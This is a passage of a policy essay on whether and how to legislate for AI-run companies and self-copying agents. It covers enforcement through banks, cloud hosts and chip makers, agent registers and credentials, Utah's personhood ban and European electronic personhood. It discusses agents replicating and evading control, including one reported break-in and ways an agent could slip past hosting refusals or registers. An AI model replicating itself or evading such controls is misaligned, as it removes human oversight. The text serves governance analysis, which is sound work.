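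LoPucki went too far in concluding that competition between jurisdictions makes control of AI-run companies virtually impossible. Bearer shares, which belonged to whoever held the certificate, once let owners stay anonymous almost anywhere. Under international pressure, many governments abolished or restricted them, including Britain in 2015. But this took decades, and governments agreed that anonymous ownership helped criminals. They have no such agreement about AI-run companies, and Delaware is considering a charter for them.

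### Who could stop an agent in practice

Enforcement depends less on the company register than on the businesses that supply an agent with money, computers, a model or parts.

| Who enforces | What they can stop | What they need | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and payment firms | Accounts, card payments, and the exchange of digital coins for ordinary money | Checks on who controls a customer, not only on the customer's name | Human figureheads; trade carried out entirely in cryptocurrency |
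| Cloud providers | Rented servers for new copies | Proof of identity, monitoring, and a way to warn other providers | Stolen computers, privately owned hardware, careless or foreign hosts |
| Developers of closed models | Every agent that sends queries to the model | Records that link accounts under common control | Open models and stolen weights |
| Makers of robots and parts | Physical copies | Sales records for parts that few firms can make | Ordinary motors and chips; second-hand parts |

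Banks are the best place to enforce a limit on ownership. They already have a legal duty to identify their customers, and an agent acquiring a building or a fleet of lorries will usually need ordinary money at some point. Banks can do little about copying, because a copy can run on a stolen computer without paying anyone.

Cloud providers are better placed to limit copying, but an agent needs only one that will host it. Suppose 95% of hosting firms refused to serve unattended agents. If each firm decided independently, an agent that applied to 50 would have about a 92% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.95^50). The refusals would still help, because officials could concentrate on the few remaining firms, and those firms might not have enough suitable chips for a large population of agents.

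The developer of a closed model can act fastest, because it can cut off thousands of copies of an agent at once, but it cannot do this to agents that run on open models. Equipment can also enforce limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a platform, launched by the chipmaker Nvidia in September 2026, that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave, using separate hardware. But the operator has to install the platform, and an operator who wants an agent to spread will not install it.

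For now, makers of robot parts can enforce the restrictions most easily, because robots still can't make many of the components they need. A supplier of precision motors would notice if a factory suddenly ordered ten times as many. The supplier's records would be less useful for detecting robots built from parts that any hobby shop sells.

### Registering agents and their copies

Restrictions would be easier to enforce if agents had to identify themselves. Arbel and co-authors (2026) distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links each action to the human behind it. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with consistent goals, among millions of programs that may be copies of one another. A court needs thin identity to order compensation for someone an agent has harmed, but a regulator that wants to fine or suspend the agent needs thick identity, because otherwise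 it may punish one copy while others keep running.

*How to Count AIs* proposes to supply both through an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. The human owners provide the thin identity. The company would also own the computing power and other resources its agents need, so the agents would have a reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. Arbel and the co-authors expect this to produce stable groups, which courts could treat as single units that respond to liability. The proposal is meant to solve the problem of a thousand copies with separate accounts, but it rests on a prediction from economic theory, and it assumes that agents can judge one another's goals and have no good source of computing power outside the company.

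The November 2026 proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI* relies on a register in which a legal person answers for every agent. Its definition of an AI agent includes any agent that another agent creates, "including a copy of itself", so each copy would have to be registered too. Software would check an agent's authority whenever the agent tried to act, so revoking that authority would serve as a legal kill switch. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that today's technical standards can prove that an agent exists and that some system authorised it, but can't establish who is legally responsible for it.

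The scheme needs a trustworthy register, businesses that turn away unregistered agents, and a way to tell a registered agent from its copy. The last is hard because, if an agent's credential is a file, a perfect copy of the agent includes a perfect copy of the credential, and a business can't tell which one it is dealing with. Engineers can keep the secret part of the credential in a chip designed not to release it, so that a copy on another machine cannot prove that it is the registered agent. Every machine that runs a registered agent would then need such a chip.

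The gap in company law would also weaken the register. The register accepts any legal person as the responsible party, so an LLC with no members could register a thousand agents and have no money to pay damages for what they do. Because the register is meant to keep a human answerable, it has to record one.

Some agents would never appear in the register. The proposal lists participants outside the framework among its limits, and suggests that most organisations already contain agents whose use nobody approved. An employer could bring those into the register by blocking unregistered agents from its network, but criminals would choose to keep theirs out. Once most legitimate agents carried credentials, a criminal's agent would stand out, like a lorry without number plates, but only where somebody was checking. As of November 2026 the proposal had no tests of how well it works, and it lists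 such tests as an open question.

### The challenge to Utah's law

Bans on personhood also depend on courts accepting that a legislature can impose them. Utah's statute bans legal personhood for animals as well as AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which campaigns for legal rights for animals, and Joel Ban challenged the statute in a state court in Salt Lake City on 29 January 2025. According to Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, the bill's sponsor cited the group's earlier case on behalf of Happy, an elephant in New York, as one reason for the bill.

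The complaint relies on four provisions of Utah's constitution, which concern the separation of powers, special privileges, access to the courts and the functions of judges. Its main argument is that judges develop the common law case by case, and that the legislature may change the law but not dictate in advance what judges conclude. The Nonhuman Rights Project objects only to a "universal bar" on courts recognising a nonhuman person. It concedes that Utah's courts might never recognise one, and the plaintiffs don't ask the court to give any animal or machine a right.

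The State of Utah (2025) moved to dismiss the case on 21 March 2025, arguing that the plaintiffs lack standing, meaning a personal stake that entitles them to sue. It also argued that the case raises a political question, which courts should leave to elected officials, and that the constitutional claims fail anyway. The plaintiffs filed their opposition on 4 April. The Regulatory Review described the case as still pending on 29 June 2026.

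The state's argument about standing looks strong, because the plaintiffs have to show that the law has already harmed them or is about to. If the court dismisses the case on that ground, the statute will survive without a ruling on whether it is constitutional, as happened with Albania's virtual minister. The separation-of-powers argument is harder to assess. Legislatures routinely override the common law, and defining who can hold rights seems a normal use of that power, but it is more unusual for them to tell judges what they may recognise "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

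A victory for the plaintiffs would let a Utah judge consider whether an AI system is a person if somebody raised the question, but it would not itself make any system a person. The outcome matters little to Bayern's company, because a judge can enforce its contracts by recognising the LLC as a person, without recognising the program as one.

### What would settle the matter

It would take a court case to settle the argument over companies without members. Someone could openly form a company in a state that has adopted the uniform act, write an operating agreement that removes the 90-day rule, leave the company, and wait 91 days. If a bank then refused to deal with the company on the grounds that it no longer existed, a court would have to decide whether it still existed. A second case, in a state that bans AI managers, would show whether one state has to respect another's decision. Both cases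 would be less expensive than most company litigation, and the company could run a low-risk business such as selling cloud storage.

California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and it cites the attack on Hugging Face. A judgment for California would give developers a strong reason to monitor their own agents, but it would not decide who owns what an agent earns.

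Researchers can measure whether banks and hosting firms comply. More than a decade ago, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested firms that set up shell companies. Posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous, they sent thousands of emails to such firms in 182 countries, and almost half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. A similar study could have supervised agents try to open accounts and rent servers without a human's identity, first in places with a ban or a register and then in places without one. It should report the share of firms that refused, how many firms an agent had to try before one accepted it, and how long the account stayed open.

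## Whether to legislate before the machines exist

A restriction may be a mistake if legislators write it before they know what the machines will do, even if banks and hosting firms could enforce it. But if legislators wait, the people who profit from the machines may by then be rich and organised enough to block the restriction. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and later writers named it the Collingridge dilemma.

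### The Collingridge dilemma

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's claim that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. The car was one of the technologies he studied. By the time American legislators acted against exhaust fumes, millions of people had bought cars and many lived where they could not manage without one. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds a political explanation. A new technology tends to have defenders before it has opponents, because its benefits tend to reach particular people quickly, while its harms tend to come late and fall on everybody.

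Collingridge thought control was possible, and his remedies for the dilemma included making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several options open and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people often cite the dilemma and ignore these remedies. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two similar remedies. Governments can keep their rules flexible, or they can study possible futures early, including which rules people would later accept.

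Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but varies greatly between technologies. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, governments have been best at controlling technologies that caused harm in a familiar way, that were run by a few competent organisations (as with nuclear power and airlines), or whose danger came from research rather than products in use. They have been worst at controlling abilities that are widespread and hard to define.

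Legislators already know a good deal about the problems that could arise if machines owned property or held positions in companies, because courts have long dealt with companies that cannot pay for the damage they do. A self-replicating factory would be new, but it would be large and easy to find. Software that copies itself is harder to legislate for, because anyone can run it and it has no settled definition.

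### The case for acting early

Hardly anyone today earns a living from a company that an AI agent owns or runs, so few people would fight a ban, but that could change quickly. If AI-run companies came to provide a tenth of the money Delaware collects from companies, abolishing them would cost the state more than $200 million a year, and the lawyers and registered agents who served them would also lose business.

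If a legislature bans machines from owning property early, it also has nothing to confiscate. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example would hold more than $6 billion after fifty years. A legislature that passed the ban then would have to decide who got the money, and it could face claims for compensation, since the United States Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The agents' tenants, suppliers and lenders would also have claims.

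Institutions take time to build. Britain's Parliament passed its law on verifying company directors in October 2023, but compulsory checks did not begin until about two years later, even though they only had to confirm the identities of ordinary people. A register of agents and their copies would be harder to set up. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) similarly argues that governments should develop the capacity to deal with machine consciousness before anyone can prove that a system is conscious. Unlike a badly written ban, trained officials would be useful even if the machines differed from what legislators expected.

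Delay can also do far more harm than early action. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in closely connected systems the harms of delay often multiply, while the burdens of early precautions often only add up. Copying is the clearest case. If the number of copies doubles every 30 days, a delay of 180 days leaves officials with 64 times as many to find. The argument is weaker for AI systems in company posts, because a legislature could dismiss every AI manager on a set date, however many there were.

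### The case for waiting

Early definitions tend to be wrong. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites the federal computer fraud law of 1984, under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites on an office computer. The Supreme Court did not narrow the law substantially until 2021. But early laws can also be worth having. Congress had expanded the statute in 1986, so prosecutors could use it against Robert Morris when his worm spread two years later.

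A restriction can also prevent benefits without anyone noticing. If a licence requirement stops somebody from starting a cheap AI-run bookkeeping service, a florist who would have used it never finds out. Whitby and Oliver wanted precautions against a robot takeover, but they also worried that unreasonable fear would deprive society of such benefits.

Finally, a law may make people think they have solved a problem when they have not. Utah's personhood statute does not stop a program from copying itself or require anyone to insure an agent, but a legislator who voted for it may feel less need to work on a complicated insurance bill. This danger is greater with popular symbolic laws than with technical ones, because few voters will ask whether a symbolic law did anything.

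### When acting early pays

Whether an early rule is worthwhile depends on the harm it does, the damage it would prevent, and the probability that the capability arrives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule does society 1 unit of harm a year for ten years, or 10 in all, and that the capability would do 100 units of damage if it arrived in that time without a rule. If the probability of arrival is p, the rule prevents expected damage of 100p, so it is worthwhile if p is above 10%.

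An early rule may fail, perhaps because its definition misses the machines that actually appear. If it works only half the time, it prevents expected damage of 50p, and the threshold rises to 20%. In general, with C for the rule's total cost, q for the chance that it works and L for the damage from being late, acting early pays if

p > C / (q × L).

This still assumes that legislators who wait never act. But legislators may see the capability coming in time to pass a rule, or to replace an early one that was not working. The table shows the thresholds if they get enough warning half the time. It leaves out the cost of the later rule.

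| | Early rule always works | Early rule works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10% | 20% |
| Enough warning half the time | 20% | 40% |

The cost of the rule matters just as much. A rule that cost 5 units a year and worked half the time would not be worth adopting early even if the capability were certain to arrive, because it would cost 50 units to prevent expected damage of 50. If the same rule cost a tenth of a unit a year, a 2% chance of the capability arriving would be enough to justify adopting it early.

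A rule is usually least burdensome when nobody can yet do what it forbids. Licensing factories that make nearly all their own parts would impose very little burden today, so such a rule could be worth passing even though these factories are probably far off. Requiring a licence for every AI agent would impose a heavy burden immediately. Researchers have already shown software copying itself between weakly protected computers, so the likelihood of such copying is less in doubt than whether a rule against it would work, since criminals would ignore it.

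Lawmakers are also more likely to get warning before AI agents own property than before they copy themselves. An agent has to apply to a registry to own land, and a state has to publish a bill to charter AI-run companies, but a program can start to spread without any public notice. Waiting for clear evidence is therefore more reasonable for laws on ownership than for laws on copying.

### Asilomar, 1975

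The conference on recombinant DNA is the usual example of successful early action. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins.

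About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers agreed on their own principles in 2017. They decided that most research on recombinant DNA could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, based guidelines on these recommendations in 1976. It began to relax them within a few years, as experiments revealed less danger than people had feared. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none, and by 1982 Americans could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

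The scientists made a decision that was easy to reverse, as Collingridge would later recommend. Their pause lasted about seven months, and the NIH could change its guidelines without an act of Congress. Nobody can tell whether the precautions prevented a disaster, because the organisms may never have been dangerous. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, came to regret signing it.

Asilomar is a poor model for controlling software, however. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1975, and many of them needed the NIH's money. They could also use weakened bacteria that depended on nutrients missing outside the laboratory, much as a robot might depend on parts that it cannot make. Today anyone can download an open model, and the threat of losing a grant does not deter a criminal. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the conference's success in preventing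 accidents among cooperative scientists is not evidence that the same approach would prevent deliberate misuse.

### Europe's electronic persons

The European Parliament considered a much broader set of rules before most of the machines existed. In May 2016, its legal affairs committee drafted a motion suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons". Robot makers objected at once. Patrick Schwarzkopf of the German engineering association VDMA said in Fortune's *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016) that such a legal framework could come "in 50 years but not in 10 years". He thought it would be bureaucratic and stunt the industry, but he accepted that self-driving cars would soon need rules. Susanne Bieller of the trade association EUnited Robotics complained in Science|Business' *Treating robots like electronic people is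 a bad idea* (2016) that politicians were looking for solutions to "problems that don’t exist yet".

In February 2017, the full European Parliament adopted a cautious version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which asked the European Commission to consider electronic personhood "in the long run" as one of several options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The non-binding resolution stated that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. Mady Delvaux, who wrote the committee's report, compared the proposed status to that of a company, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry*. Joanna Bryson told the magazine that putting the word "person" in the draft was probably asking for trouble.

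In April 2018, more than 150 experts told the Commission in an open letter that the status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and that science fiction had distorted Parliament's idea of robots (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). They also feared that it would let manufacturers avoid liability (MIT Technology Review, 2018, *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights*). By June, the letter had 257 signatories. One of them wrote that Parliament should have studied robotics far more thoroughly before raising the idea, and that its definition of autonomy was unclear (RENFORCE Blog, 2018, *Legal Status of Robots*). Parliament had defined autonomy as the ability to make and carry out decisions without outside control, but somebody always has to build the robot, and even a very simple program could count as making decisions.

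The experts largely won. In November 2019, the Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies concluded that there was no current need to make machines legal persons, because people or companies were generally responsible for the risks behind any harm. An electronic person would also need its own money to pay claims, and if it had too little, victims would still pursue the humans behind it. In its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25, the European Parliament agreed that legal personality was unnecessary.

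*Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, from the CDSL research group at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, criticises the European Parliament for choosing ad hoc changes to existing law over a new framework. But such changes are easier to correct than a new kind of legal person, and European legislators have since had to change course. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it. A revised product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

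Because the 2017 resolution was not binding, Parliament could easily change its mind. If robots had owned money and signed contracts for three years, Parliament would have had to decide what happened to the money and the contracts. The episode therefore supports discussing a new legal status early but waiting to grant it.

Schwarzkopf's ten-year prediction ended in June 2026, and he was right that European law would still have no electronic persons. But proposals for a new legal status now mainly concern software, not the factory robots that his organization's members sold. Delaware has drafted a law for companies with AI managers, and Argentina's president wants companies that AI would own. The Commission's experts gave a confident answer about liability but expressly declined to say whether an AI system might one day sit on a company's board, so their answer does not cover the AI managers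 in Delaware's draft.

### Laws without an exit

The American personhood bans are binding, and they take the opposite position from the 2016 draft. Writing in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that none of them has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, and that none distinguishes today's systems from later ones. He argues that a ban would have the same wording whether it was right or wrong about machines, and would include no way to correct a mistake.

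Rost exaggerates when he says that such laws close the question permanently, since any legislature can repeal its own statute. But legislatures seldom revisit a law unless somebody presses them to, and the machines that a mistaken ban would harm could not do so. Rost suggests two remedies that would leave the ban in force for now:

- *A sunset clause.* Oklahoma's bill, for example, could have lapsed after ten years unless legislators renewed it.
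- *A trigger for review.* If a body such as the National Academies found that scientific understanding of AI systems' mental states had materially changed, legislators would have to review the ban.

Rost also praises Britain for setting up a committee on animal sentience instead of legislating which species qualify, though the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 does list the animals it covers. The Act also lets ministers add other invertebrates without a new act. While the bill was before Parliament, the government extended the list to octopuses, crabs and their relatives after a scientific review it had commissioned. This is good evidence for Rost's broader point, because the scientists' findings changed the law within months. It also shows that a legislature can write a definite list and still make it easy to correct.

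Critics of sunset clauses can reply that an expiry date lets lobbyists plan when to spend their money. Opponents of an expiring law also don't have to win a vote to repeal it, because they only have to block its renewal. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 after gun groups campaigned against renewal. An expiring law can also end by accident. Congress renewed the expiring provisions of the PATRIOT Act, Rost's own example, several times, but three of them lapsed in March 2020 because the House and the Senate could not agree on the terms.

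The danger would be greater for restrictions on AI if the restricted companies meanwhile grew rich from business the law still allowed. Legislators would then face the powerful interests they had hoped to avoid by acting early.

The risk of a sunset clause depends on what happens when the law lapses. Oklahoma's personhood ban, had it passed, could have expired with little risk, because AI systems would still not be legal persons unless a court or the legislature made them so. But if a ban on releasing self-copying agents lapsed, somebody could lawfully release one the next day, and a later vote could not recall the copies. That ban should stay in force until legislators vote to change it. Delaware's proposed trial is safer in this respect because the permission to run the companies would expire, so the experiment would end if legislators could not agree to extend it.

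A review trigger gives lobbyists no date to prepare for and keeps the law in force during the review. But somebody has to commission and pay for the study, and people would argue over whether a change was "material". A trigger based only on consciousness would also fail to address the sponsors' main concern, which is who pays for accidents. The trigger could also include practical findings, such as evidence that insurers can price the risk of an AI manager or that an agent has supported itself for a year.

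### How much detail to fix now

Legislators who decide to act early still have to choose how specific to be. A rule on self-replication could take any of these forms:

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A person must answer for every lasting copy of an agent | Nobody knows exactly what it requires until courts decide cases |
| Duty | Whoever releases an agent must register it, insure it and be able to shut down every copy | It needs officials to enforce it, and small developers may not be able to afford it |
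| Detailed code | No agent may have more than ten copies, and each must carry a credential in a set format | It becomes outdated when engineers change their designs |

The less specific parts of the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics have aged best. The principle that humans should keep control of intelligent machines still has wide support, and people still propose registers and compulsory insurance. But the resolution also said that it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form that humans can understand. Nobody can fully do this for today's large language models, so a binding version of that requirement would have banned them or gone unenforced.

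Its definition of a smart robot turned out even worse, because it required "at least a minor physical support". A law using this definition might have required people to register a robot lawnmower but not the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

European legislators had a similar problem with the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, and legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises the Act for relying on fixed categories that assume people can define risks in advance. *Architecture Without an Architect?* reviews the work of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who would avoid banning AI techniques, because many have both harmful and harmless uses, and would focus instead on what systems can do. Rules about capabilities are better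 than rules about a technique that engineers may abandon, but they can still be too broad, as a ban on every system able to copy itself would be.

Parliament's 2020 resolution suggested a more practical compromise. The law would impose strict liability on operators of high-risk systems, and an annex would list those systems. The Commission would review the list at least every six months and could amend it without new legislation. A law on replication could likewise require agents to be registered and insured, and leave the quota and the amount of insurance to regulations. Companies would have to lobby over the list repeatedly, and a mistake might last six months instead of decades.

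Criminal law leaves less room for this flexibility, because people must be able to tell in advance which acts could lead to prison. A legislature that wants to punish replication now should therefore limit the offence to knowingly releasing an agent that makes lasting copies without approval, and leave doubtful cases to registration and insurance.
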